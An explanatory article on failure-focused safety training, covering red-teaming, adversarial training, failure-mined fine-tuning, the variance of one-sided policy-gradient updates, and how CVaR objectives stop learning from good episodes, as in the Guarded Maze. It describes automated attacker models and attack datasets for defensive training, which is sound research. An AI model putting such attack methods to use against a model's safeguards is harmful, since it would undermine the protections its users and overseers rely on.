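# What safety training loses when it learns only from failures

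## Why safety training concentrates on failures

Safety training is the part of an AI model's development that aims to make harmful behaviour rare. A language model might give instructions for a weapon or obey a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and a self-driving car might crash. Much of safety training is failure-focused training, in which developers look for cases where the model behaves badly and use them to change it. The methods vary, but in many of them most of each update to the model comes from bad outcomes. During training, the model usually behaves well far more often than it behaves badly, but some of these methods make little or no use of the good behaviour.

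Safety training concentrates on failures partly because even rare ones add up when a model has many users. OpenAI alone reports more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). If each sent one query a day, and the model failed disastrously once in a million queries, there would be about a thousand disasters a day. Testing before release would almost certainly miss the problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions daily. A test of a thousand queries has roughly a 0.1% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure.

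An average score hides the problem too. Suppose a good answer scores 1 and a disaster scores −1,000. At one disaster per million answers, the average drops from 1 to about 0.999. A training method that maximises the average could make up the difference by improving every other answer by 0.1%, without making disasters any rarer. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses "high-stakes" for settings where developers want good average performance but also need to avoid even a single catastrophic failure.

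Ordinary training also tends to run out of failures to learn from. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model produces that output during training (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*). The probability can still fall indirectly, for instance when the model generalises from a similar case. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs, so those that remain get less and less direct correction. A run of 100,000 responses has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) makes a similar argument about highly reliable agents, that plain random sampling, on which perhaps 99% of the reinforcement-learning literature then relied, cannot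 provide the necessary guarantees when failures are that rare. The obvious response is to search for failures deliberately and give them more weight.

### How a model learns from an outcome

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action a model could take in each situation. A language model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. An episode is one complete attempt. In a video game it may run to thousands of moves, but for a language model it usually consists of one prompt and one response (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The return is the total reward from an episode.

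A chat response has no built-in score as a game does, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of responses. It outputs a number that estimates how much people would like a response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, normally by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of good answers to example prompts. Next they collect human preferences and fit the reward model to them. Finally the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

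That last algorithm is usually some form of policy gradient, and its core fits on one line:

change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

Here π(response | prompt) is the probability the model gave to the response it produced, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability. R is the return, and the baseline, b, is a reference value, such as the average return in the batch. The update raises the log-probability of the response if the return exceeded the baseline and lowers it if the return fell short, in proportion to the difference.

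If three of four responses to the same prompt score 1 and the other scores 0, the average is 0.75. Subtracting that average as a baseline gives each good response a weight of +0.25 and the bad one a weight of −0.75. Without a baseline, the weights would be 1 and 0, and the bad response would lose probability only because the good ones gained it.

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, because probabilities must sum to one and an equal push on everything the model does therefore cancels out. The baseline reduces noise, which can be severe when the estimate rests on few episodes. But the cancellation depends on averaging over everything the model does. If a method discards some episodes, the choice of baseline can affect what the model learns as well as how noisily it learns.

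Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula, with the weight fixed at one and a response that usually comes from a source other than the model. It only raises the probability of the responses it trains on, so *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as learning from positive samples. RLHF normally also includes a penalty on the distance between the model's current outputs and those of the model it started from (the KL penalty). This limits how much training can disturb the model's earlier behaviour, although Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now turn it off.

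### Three forms of failure-focused training

Tail-risk objectives maximise the average return over the worst fraction of episodes, α, instead of over all episodes. This average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The approach comes from fields such as driving, robotic surgery and finance. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, which runs a batch of N episodes and computes the update from the αN with the lowest returns. The risk level α is often between 1% and 5%. With 400 episodes and α at 5%, the method uses 20 and drops 380. The dropped episodes help set the cut-off but contribute nothing else, though the developer had to run them all.

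Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model does especially badly, then trains the model on them. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research built a classifier to catch story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier mistook for harmless ones, and a language model paraphrased them. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that the classifier already caught, so the data excluded its successes against those attacks. However, they kept most of the ordinary stories, and fewer than 19,000 of the 166,210 labelled passages used for the final classifier came from attacks. Contractors using a purpose-built tool took 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the final classifier.

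OpenAI now does this at the scale of its largest models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model against a varied population of defenders. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing its original task. OpenAI then mixed the attacker's prompts into GPT-5.6's wider capability and safety training. This is a mild case of failure-focused training. The search selects prompts likely to cause failures, but the reinforcement learning that follows also rewards good responses to them, and the rest of the training continues alongside.

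To fine-tune on failure-mined data, developers first collect cases in which the model failed, then train on them. The cases come from a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses), an automated attack or a monitor. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, the researchers kept only responses that scored below 3 on a five-point scale, which left 3,808 questions. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write better answers to these questions, then trained the model to prefer the new answers to its own. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes a simpler method in which developers collect 1,024 attack prompts, generate a refusal for each by instructing the target model to refuse, and run supervised fine-tuning on the pairs. Filtering for failures leaves out the attacks that the model withstood, so the data contain the right answer only if someone adds it.

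Failures can also come from real use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI has AI judges review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's specification for model behaviour. Sheahan discusses this filter as a way to detect failures, but it could also be used to select conversations for training.

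Developers often add examples of good behaviour back into the data before they train. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle, which repeatedly sent the Phi-3 models to a red team and fine-tuned them on safety data mixed with standard preference data. In *ReSI* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues both focus more narrowly on failures and restore more good behaviour. Their filter keeps only records in which an attack drew an unsafe response, and their short pilot runs use only safety examples. For full-scale training, an automated search can add examples from earlier safety training and general tasks such as mathematics problems, and it tunes the proportions. Some candidate methods also include harmless requests that resemble the attacks, to limit over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests). Zheng and colleagues reject any update that damages instruction-following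 too much or makes the model refuse too often.

### What a success can teach

How much a method loses by dropping successes depends on what the model would have learned from them.

A success shows that an action was good. In the policy-gradient formula, R − b is then positive, and the update makes the action more likely. A failure shows that an action was bad, which is often less specific information. Lowering the probability of one response must raise the total probability of the others, but the failure doesn't show which of them should become more likely. A small language model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which it writes. Even a two-token answer then has 2.5 billion possible forms, and learning that one of them is bad does little to identify a good one.

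A success can also show what the right action looks like, but it doesn't have to be the model's own. A person or another model can write the right answer, and supervised fine-tuning can train the model to copy it. Datasets that pair each attack with a refusal work this way, even if the model has never refused such an attack by itself. An agent learning a maze by trial and error typically has no such examples to copy, so it has to find the safe route by chance, and the training method has to keep the episode in which it does.

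Safety training also needs to specify which ordinary behaviour must not change. Training against attacks changes parameters that the model also uses to answer ordinary questions, such as those about cooking. Including a cooking example in the same batch discourages the update from making those answers worse, even if the model already answers such questions well and may learn nothing new from the example. A benign anchor is a term in the training loss, computed on ordinary prompts, that serves this purpose. The general-task data in *ReSI* have a similar purpose, as does the KL penalty, which uses the starting model as its reference and needs no new examples of success.

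Discarding successes may simply waste data. According to Greenberg and colleagues, tail-risk training at a risk level of α reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α, so at a level of 5% it uses its episodes about one-twentieth as efficiently as ordinary training does. A developer with enough computing power could make up for this by running more episodes. Greenberg and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions the good strategies never reach the optimiser and learning stops altogether. This problem is more serious, because more episodes of the same kind would not help much.

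Concentrating on failures may also lose almost nothing. Late in training a model succeeds at most of what it tries, so failures become rarer and one more success may teach it very little. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that samples low-reward outputs and makes them less likely, using a small language model, a single prompt and answers of at most two tokens. Bad outputs, mostly swear words, became much rarer than under standard reinforcement learning, while the average reward stayed nearly identical. Ziegler and colleagues likewise found no loss of performance on ordinary stories. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that penalising low-reward outputs more heavily usually reduces average performance. In both experiments the researchers also added failures to ordinary training rather than replacing it, which is an easier test than learning from failures alone.

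## How much a training step can learn from failures alone

A one-sided update is a training step computed from successes alone or from failures alone. In the simplest case, both kinds of update have the same average effect, so discarding the successes introduces no bias. But it can make the step much noisier, so training needs more episodes before the step reliably points in the right direction.

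In the simplest case, the model responds to a single prompt and either succeeds (return 1) or fails (return 0). Training aims to raise the probability of success, p.

### Why either half is enough on average

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented the REINFORCE family of policy-gradient algorithms. He proved that their average update follows the gradient of the expected return for any baseline that does not depend on the response. With returns of 1 and 0, the expected return is p, so with no baseline

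∇p = average of (R × score)

where the score is the term ∇ log π(response | prompt) from the policy-gradient formula.

The scores average to zero, which is why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Separating successes from failures gives

p × (average score of successes) + (1 − p) × (average score of failures) = 0

Failures have a return of zero, so the successes supply the whole of ∇p, and the failures' term must be equal and opposite:

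∇p = p × (average score of successes) = −(1 − p) × (average score of failures)

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to compare ways of weighting responses in language-model training. A baseline of 0 gives failures a weight of zero, which produces the successes-only update. A baseline of 1 gives successes a weight of zero and failures a weight of −1, which produces the failures-only update.

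A single failure does not show which other response is better. But training on many failures lowers the probability of each bad response, which on net moves probability from failures to successes. In a model with a separate parameter for each response, every good response gains in proportion to the probability it already had, even if it never appears in the training data. A good response that the model almost never gives therefore gains almost nothing.

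How a developer averages the failures also matters. If the method divides by the number of failures instead of the number of episodes, the average update becomes ∇p/(1 − p). Russo (2026) proves the equivalent result for successes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, where the first step of imitating them follows ∇p/p. For a single prompt this changes only the step size, but across several prompts, dividing by each prompt's own failure rate gives more weight to prompts that rarely fail. A prompt with a 1% failure rate gets a multiplier of 100, and one with a 50% failure rate gets a multiplier of 2. Training then minimises the logarithm of the failure rate, so cutting it from 1% to 0.5% counts as much as cutting it from 50% to 25%. That may suit a developer who worries about rare disasters, but it is a different objective from maximising the average success rate.

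### The noise when one choice decides everything

The worked example below does not come from a published source. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and takes a safe action with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and an unsafe action otherwise. The score is 1 − p after a safe action and −p after an unsafe one, and the true gradient of p is p(1 − p).

- The successes-only update is 1 − p with probability p, and otherwise zero. Its variance per episode is p(1 − p)² − p²(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)³.
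- The failures-only update is p with probability 1 − p, and otherwise zero. Its variance per episode is p²(1 − p) − p²(1 − p)² = p³(1 − p).

At p = 0.99, the true gradient is 0.0099. Learning from successes alone gives an update of 0.01, almost exactly the true gradient, in an average of 99 episodes out of 100. Learning from failures alone gives an update of 0.99 in an average of one episode out of 100 and zero in the rest. The variance from failures alone is about 9,800 times as large, so a developer would need about 9,800 times as many episodes to estimate the gradient equally well.

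The usual mean baseline, which subtracts p from the return, is barely better here. Its variance is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)², or 0.0095 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.0097 from failures alone. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the average reward is not always the best baseline, because the best choice also depends on the size of the scores. In this example the best baseline is 1 − p, which removes the noise entirely. At p = 0.99 that is 0.01, very close to the zero baseline of the successes-only update. Developers rarely compute the best baseline for a large model because measuring the size of the score takes a lot of computation, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) notes. They normally use the expected reward instead.

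### The noise from choices that do not affect safety

The one-parameter example overstates the value of successes, because the model makes only one choice and that choice alone decides the outcome. A language model also makes many choices that don't affect safety, such as whether to write "big" or "large". Suppose that a second parameter controls such a choice, and that its score has variance v and is independent of the outcome. The correct average change to this parameter is zero, so any change it receives is noise.

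A successes-only update changes the irrelevant parameter whenever the model succeeds, which adds pv to the variance, while a failures-only update adds (1 − p)v. If the model succeeds more than half the time, the failures-only update is therefore less noisy overall when v exceeds p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A single fifty-fifty choice between two synonyms, with its own sigmoid parameter, has a variance of 0.25, far above that threshold.

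The table shows the total variance per episode at p = 0.99, with the safety parameter and the irrelevant ones added together.

| Update | No irrelevant choices | One fifty-fifty choice | 100 such choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes alone | 0.000001 | 0.248 | 24.8 |
| Failures alone | 0.0097 | 0.0122 | 0.260 |
| Both, with the mean baseline | 0.0095 | 0.0120 | 0.257 |

One irrelevant choice is enough to reverse the ranking. With 100, the successes-only update has about 95 times the variance of the failures-only update. Real responses are closer to the right-hand column. Decugis and colleagues point out that the score of a long response is a sum of thousands of token scores, most of which have nothing to do with the reward.

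Choices that affect safety only slightly behave much like ones that don't affect it at all. Suppose a model picks equally often between two styles of answer, one of which fails 2% of the time and the other never. The model succeeds 99% of the time, and the safer style accounts for 50.5% of those successes, so one success is almost no evidence of which style is better. But every failure comes from the riskier style. A training step that uses only successes has about 100 times the variance of one that uses only failures.

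Failures are informative here because they are rare. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A model that starts by choosing them equally often and then imitates its successes raises its success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Failures would be no more useful in that case, because they are as common as successes and both split almost evenly between the options.

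### What discarding successes costs

The relevant comparison is between keeping only failures and keeping everything but subtracting the mean, since a developer who can do the first can also do the second. Subtracting the mean gives successes a weight of 1 − p and failures a weight of −p, and the variance on irrelevant parameters is p(1 − p)v. With failures alone, the variance is (1 − p)v, which is 1/p times as large. Discarding the failures instead would multiply the mean-baseline variance by 1/(1 − p).

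| Success rate p | Cost of discarding successes, 1/p | Cost of discarding failures, 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 100 |

Successes matter most when they are rare. For the same precision on these parameters, training on failures alone needs about 20 times as many episodes when the success rate is 5%, but only about 1% more episodes when it is 99%.

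The number of episodes a method drops can therefore be a poor guide to what it loses. The method described earlier runs 400 episodes and keeps the worst 20. If those 20 are the only failures and the other 380 are plain successes, p is 95%, and discarding 95% of the episodes raises the variance on irrelevant parameters by only about 5%.

However, p is the success rate on the prompts used for training, which may be much lower than the rate in ordinary use. A developer who searches for attacks looks for prompts on which the model usually fails. If the model resists an attack only one time in 20, p is 5% for that prompt, even if the model behaves well almost everywhere else. The few responses in which it resisted are then the most valuable, and a filter that keeps only failures discards them.

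The factor 1/p also depends on the assumption that successes and failures have scores of similar size. Decugis and colleagues note that failed responses from language models are often longer, and in their runs these responses also contained less probable tokens. Both differences tend to make the scores larger. If the score variance is twice as large for failures as for successes, the factor for discarding successes rises from 20 to 38 at a 5% success rate, and from 2 to 2.7 at 50%. At 99% it is still only about 1.02.

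### Batches that contain no failure

Variance per episode describes what happens over many batches, but a single batch may contain no failures, and a failures-only update is then zero. At a 1% failure rate, a batch of 100 episodes has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none. A batch would need about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Keeping the successes does not solve this if the method subtracts the batch average. When every episode has a return of 1, the average is also 1 and every weight is zero. This happens often because many methods compare only a few responses to each prompt. With eight responses and a 1% failure rate, about 92% of groups contain no failure. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two mathematics and reasoning datasets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one dataset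 and 27.1% in the other produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, so the rest gave the model nothing to learn from.

With a baseline of zero, a batch of successes still produces an update, which makes every sampled response more likely. In the one-parameter example, this update moves the parameter in the right direction, but in a long text, most of the update reinforces whichever irrelevant choices the model made.

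One solution is to sample failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao and colleagues considered a target distribution of the current model's responses with rewards below a threshold. Lowering the probability of samples from that distribution gives the failures-only update divided by the failure rate. In practice, their method can only approximate such samples. In limited tests, the threshold version did worse than one that gave every response some weight, with more for lower rewards. They suspect this is partly because the threshold version provides no signal when none of the samples falls below the threshold.

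### Where real training departs from the simple case

The derivation assumes binary outcomes, fresh samples from the current model and exact labels. Mathematics problems with an automatic checker can come close to meeting all three, but safety training often does not.

Reward models usually output graded scores instead of 1 or 0. With graded scores, a model trained only on failures cannot learn which of the better responses is best. If the worst episodes all have the same return, comparing them also gives no gradient.

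Failure-mined data usually breaks the assumption of fresh samples, because developers collect failures from one version of a model and then take many training steps on them. The scores of old responses no longer average to zero under the new model, so successes and failures stop being interchangeable. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of updates, there are only two ways to train on such data that leave the best policy unchanged once the model reaches it. One is to reweight each response by how much more or less likely it is under the best policy than under the model that produced it, but the noise from these weights typically grows exponentially with the length of the response. The other is to include a KL penalty and set the baseline to one particular value, so a developer cannot simply set it to 0 or 1 by dropping the failures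 or the successes.

The one-parameter example shows how failures from an older model can distort training. Suppose the data come from a model that was safe 90% of the time, and the current model is safe 99% of the time. The true gradient is 0.0099. The old successes give an average update of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which is close. The old failures give 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, which is ten times too large. As the model approaches perfect safety, the update from old successes shrinks to zero, but the update from old failures approaches 0.1. Training would keep trying to correct mistakes that the model no longer makes. In a large model, this could harm other behaviour that depends on the same parameters. Imitating a fixed set of successes ends when the model matches them, and Russo proves that a model that matches them exactly succeeds at least as often as the one that produced them.

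The derivation does not cover datasets that pair each attack with a newly written refusal, because the result of training on them depends on how good the refusals are and how well the model generalises from them.

Labels are rarely exact either, because they often come from a classifier or another model. The two halves remain equivalent whatever the labels are, but training raises the rate of responses labelled as successes. Suppose 1% of responses are real failures and a judge also flags 1% of the good ones at random, so that about half of the flagged responses are good. The average update keeps its direction and shrinks by only 1%, but the noise that failures alone add to irrelevant parameters doubles. Systematic errors are worse. If the judge tends to flag harmless answers that mention weapons, training makes those answers less likely, and collecting more data does not help.

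The optimiser can also break the equivalence. A failures-only update slightly raises every token that did not appear in the batch. In plain gradient ascent, the push is proportional to the token's probability, so it is negligible for rare tokens. But most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so a tiny but consistent push can produce a full-sized step. Decugis and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of Adam, all the tokens missing from a batch rise by the same amount, however unlikely they were. In runs that weighted successes and failures unequally, they found that more than 99.9% of the vocabulary had moved in the same direction along the main component of the change to the model's output layer. Even so, Mu and colleagues found that reasoning models trained only on wrong answers can rival those trained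 on both right and wrong answers.

Finally, updates with the same variance at a single step can lead to different results over a whole training run. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues trained a model to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that favoured the worst. They used natural policy gradient, which rescales the update to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, and compared two baselines that produce the same variance, one above the best baseline and one below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower one, some settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. A low baseline reinforces most of what the model has just done, so it can lock in early mediocre choices, while a high one makes the model less likely to repeat itself and keeps it trying alternatives.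 *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise concludes that in natural policy gradient, the usual expected-reward baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, since their variance is unbounded with or without it. For binary outcomes, the failures-only update has the higher baseline, so it may explore more over a whole run than the successes-only update.

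## How a worst-case objective stops seeing good episodes

When success and failure have fixed definitions, training only on failures still moves the model in the right direction on average. Tail-risk training instead counts an episode as bad if it ranks in the worst fraction α of the agent's current episodes, so the cut-off moves as the agent changes. If too many episodes are equally bad, the update can shrink to zero even though good episodes keep occurring.

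### CVaR and its policy gradient

Suppose an agent completes ten episodes with these returns:

−40, −20, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10

Suppose ten episodes have an average return of zero, and the worst two returns are −40 and −20. At a risk level of 20%, only those two episodes count. The quantile, q, is the return at the cut-off, −20, and CVaR is the average of the two returns, −30. If one of the best returns rose from 10 to 1,000, the overall average would rise to 99, but CVaR would still be −30.

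Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the policy gradient that later papers treat as the standard method. Each update has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort them by return, and set q to the return of the episode at position αN from the bottom.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. Multiply the score of each remaining episode by R − q, add up the results and divide by αN.

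In one line:

gradient of CVaR ≈ (1/αN) × sum of (R − q) × score, over episodes with R ≤ q

The score of an episode is the sum of ∇ log π over all its actions. With 400 episodes and α at 5%, at most 19 of the 20 worst episodes affect the update, because the one that sets the cut-off has a weight of zero. No weight is ever positive, so the method never directly reinforces a good episode.

The choice of baseline matters because the scores of the worst 5% do not average to zero. Subtracting q accounts for the movement of the cut-off. If the agent stops producing a very bad episode, one from just above the cut-off takes its place in the worst 5%. That episode has a return close to q, so the improvement is about q − R. Tamar and colleagues show that without this baseline, the error in the gradient can be arbitrarily large.

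### The cost in samples

Averaging over αN episodes instead of N makes the update noisier, which causes the 1/α loss in sample efficiency described earlier. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a developer knew the cut-off exactly and could sample only from the worst fraction α of episodes, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most α times its usual value, or one-twentieth at a risk level of 5%. The update would then use every episode, and training would be about as efficient as ordinary policy gradient. In practice, a developer can usually control only some of the conditions, such as the traffic in a driving simulator, so the sampling can only approximate this.

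The problem is worst at very low risk levels. In one experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained an agent to play Tetris with 200 games per update and a risk level α of 1%, so the worst 1% was just two games. When they used importance sampling, which draws episodes from a different distribution and reweights them to correct for the change, training converged more than twice as fast.

Estimating the cut-off from the same batch also introduces a bias. Tamar and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so running more episodes reduces both the bias and the noise.

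### When the worst episodes are all equally bad

More episodes do not help if the worst episodes all have the same return. Suppose a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, and β is larger than α. The cut-off q then equals that return. Each of these episodes has a weight of R − q = 0, and the method discards all the others, so the gradient is zero.

In the simplest case, an episode returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With 400 episodes and α at 5%, a batch with 19 or fewer failures has a cut-off of 1. Each failure then gets a weight of −1, which gives the failures-only update from the previous section, multiplied by 1/α. But a batch with 20 or more failures has a cut-off of 0 and produces no update. If an agent fails 10% of the time, only about one batch in 10,000 has few enough failures to produce an update. The method can therefore improve an agent that already fails less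 than 5% of the time, but it does almost nothing for one that fails much more often.

The problem is in the objective as well as the estimate. An agent that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 9% of the time both have a CVaR of zero at this risk level, because the worst 5% of their episodes are all failures. A small improvement doesn't change that, so the true gradient is also zero.

A good strategy can then appear in many batches without affecting the policy. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. Later papers often apply the term more loosely to any method that discards good episodes, whether or not learning stops.

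Greenberg and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance of escape. If the policy has a flat tail of width β, the probability that the cut-off rises above it at any point in the next n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

Training can escape only if a batch contains fewer than αN of the equally bad episodes, when the expected number is βN. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely the average of independent samples is to fall far from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2N(β − α)²) for one batch. If a batch doesn't allow escape, the policy stays unchanged and the same bound applies to the next batch, so the probability of escaping within n batches is at most n exp(−2N(β − α)²).

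With N = 400, α = 5% and β = 25%, a batch would need fewer than 20 bad episodes for the objective to include a good one, and the average is 100. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, so the chance of this is at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per batch. Over a million training steps, it is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 80 million.

The limit is much less informative when β is close to α. At β = 10%, the formula gives 14% per batch, but the real chance, calculated above, is one in 10,000. A single escape also produces only one useful update, which may not be enough to leave the flat tail.

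Tamar and colleagues' proofs assume that returns are continuous, which rules out flat tails. For discrete rewards, they suggest adding a tiny amount of random noise to the return, and they consider the issue unimportant in practice. The noise restores a gradient that on average points away from the flat tail, but the gradient is proportional to the noise and so is also tiny. Their Tetris agent learned without difficulty from discrete rewards, but it started from a policy that ordinary training had already improved, and its games probably ended with many different scores.

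### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a small navigation task, the Guarded Maze, in which the standard method stops learning from successful episodes. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter of an 8-by-8 maze and tries to reach a fixed target worth 16 points. It moves one unit at a time, with some random error. It loses one point per step, up to a total of 32, and the episode ends after 160 steps if it has not reached the target.

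The short path to the target crosses a guarded zone, and the long path avoids it. In 20% of episodes, a guard is present and deducts a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent observes its own position but not whether the guard is there.

The fee for the short path averages 6.4 points over all episodes. The extra steps on the long path lose more points than that, so the short path has the higher average return. But in the worst 5% of short-path episodes, the guard charges at least 44 points and about 76 on average. An agent optimizing for those episodes should take the long path.

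Training ran for 250 updates, with 400 episodes per update and α at 5%. Early in training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long path. As the standard method learned to avoid the short path, the share of long-path episodes rose as high as 50% at around the 15th update. No long-path episodes fell in the worst 5%, so the optimiser never used them.

The worst 5% increasingly consisted of episodes in which the agent met no guard and never reached the target, all with a return of exactly −32. After about ten updates, these episodes filled the worst 5% in most batches, and the gradient was zero. By the 30th update, as many as 90% of all episodes had this return. Most of the remaining change in the policy came from momentum, by which the Adam optimiser carries over part of its earlier updates. Momentum did not move the agent away from this behaviour, because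 the earlier updates had encouraged it.

| Training method | Behaviour learned | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Short path | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | Avoids the guard, never arrives | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' modified method | Long path | 2 | −7 |

The standard method scored −32 by its own measure, better than ordinary training's −63. But it missed a strategy that scored 25 points better in the worst 5% and 34 points better on average, even though the agent had been using that strategy in up to half of its episodes.

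A larger batch would not have helped. With 4,000 episodes, the method would keep the worst 200, but if 90% of the episodes had a return of −32, 3,600 episodes could fill those places. A larger batch also makes the estimate of the cut-off more precise, so the method is less likely to escape by luck. The theorem's upper bound on the chance of escape falls exponentially as the batch size N grows.

Starting from a policy trained in the ordinary way did not help either. Such an agent can already reach the target, but it has learned to take the short path. Greenberg and colleagues report that this warm start only encourages that path. If CVaR training later discourages the short path, the agent may hardly ever try the long one, leaving little good behaviour to build on. In Tetris, by contrast, cautious and ordinary play probably share more skills, so a warm start is more useful.

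### Bad luck and bad choices

The underlying problem is that a return depends on both the agent's choices and the conditions it happened to face. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that the standard gradient treats a high return the same way whether it came from good actions or from luck.

In the Guarded Maze, a short-path episode without a guard returns about 10 points, and a long-path episode returns about 2. An episode that fails to reach the goal returns −32, and a short-path episode with a fee of 76 returns about −66. Long-path episodes therefore rank below the lucky short-path episodes and above the bad outcomes. As a result, the worst 5% of episodes include the outcomes the agent should avoid but not the long path, which is the best alternative.

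Training only on the highest returns would fail for the opposite reason, because it would favour the short path on days when the guard was absent. Comparing strategies is informative only under the same conditions. When the guard would deduct 76 points, for example, the long path is better by about 68.

Greenberg and colleagues therefore argue that training should concentrate on difficult conditions while still learning from the agent's best responses to them. To do this, their modified method samples difficult conditions more often and uses soft-risk scheduling, which starts by training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones.

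### How often the standard method fails

The failure occurs in more than one version of the maze. In the original, step costs are limited to 32 points, so never reaching the target scores better than the short path does in its worst 5% of episodes. Mead and colleagues removed the limit, so that an agent that wandered until time ran out lost about 160 points, far worse than the short path's average of −54 in its worst 5% of episodes. In all six runs, the standard method still failed to reach the target.

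They also tested a version of PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, that trained only on the worst 5% of episodes. Two of its six runs found the long path, one found the short path and three never reached the target. PPO compares the rewards that follow each action with a learned prediction for the current state, so it can still learn when all the total returns are equal. This may explain why it sometimes succeeded.

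In a second experiment by Mead and colleagues, the agent played a betting game, starting with 16 tokens and an 80% chance of winning each of six bets. The standard method learned to bet nothing. That policy returns zero every time, so the tail of the return distribution is completely flat, although careful betting would have improved even the worst 20% of games. In a driving task, the standard method learned a good route but took much longer than the alternatives.

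Luo and Delage (2026) found the same split between tasks in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. The standard method failed in a similar maze, and they attribute the failure to a flat tail during early exploration. The method learned slowly but became strongly risk-averse when the task was to balance a pendulum while avoiding a region with unpredictable rewards.

Greenberg and colleagues also had a partial success in a task where the agent decided how many computer servers to run. Their figures imply that the standard method cut the cost of the worst 1% of episodes by about a third compared with ordinary training. It also raised the average cost by about 60%, because it kept eight servers running at all times. Their modified method normally ran five, added more when demand rose, and did better on both measures.

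Failure can also depend on chance. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, Jeong and Hong (2026) trained agents to decide when to exercise a financial option, with α at 20%. They ran the standard method ten times in each of 12 settings that differed in the number of assets and the starting price. In 13 of the 120 runs, the agent collapsed into exercising the option almost immediately. These collapses occurred in eight settings, at most three times in any one. In the other four settings, the standard method came within half a percent of the best CVaR achieved by any method.

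Every episode in a given setting starts at the same price, so immediate exercise always pays the same amount. If an agent always exercises immediately, its worst episodes pay the same as all its others, which could explain why the collapsed runs did not recover. Jeong and Hong did not isolate what caused the collapse.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of returns that could follow an action, including good outcomes as well as bad ones, while most methods estimate only the average. To test whether this solves the problem, Greenberg and colleagues ran QR-DQN in the Guarded Maze. QR-DQN is an algorithm that estimates the quantiles of the return for each action.

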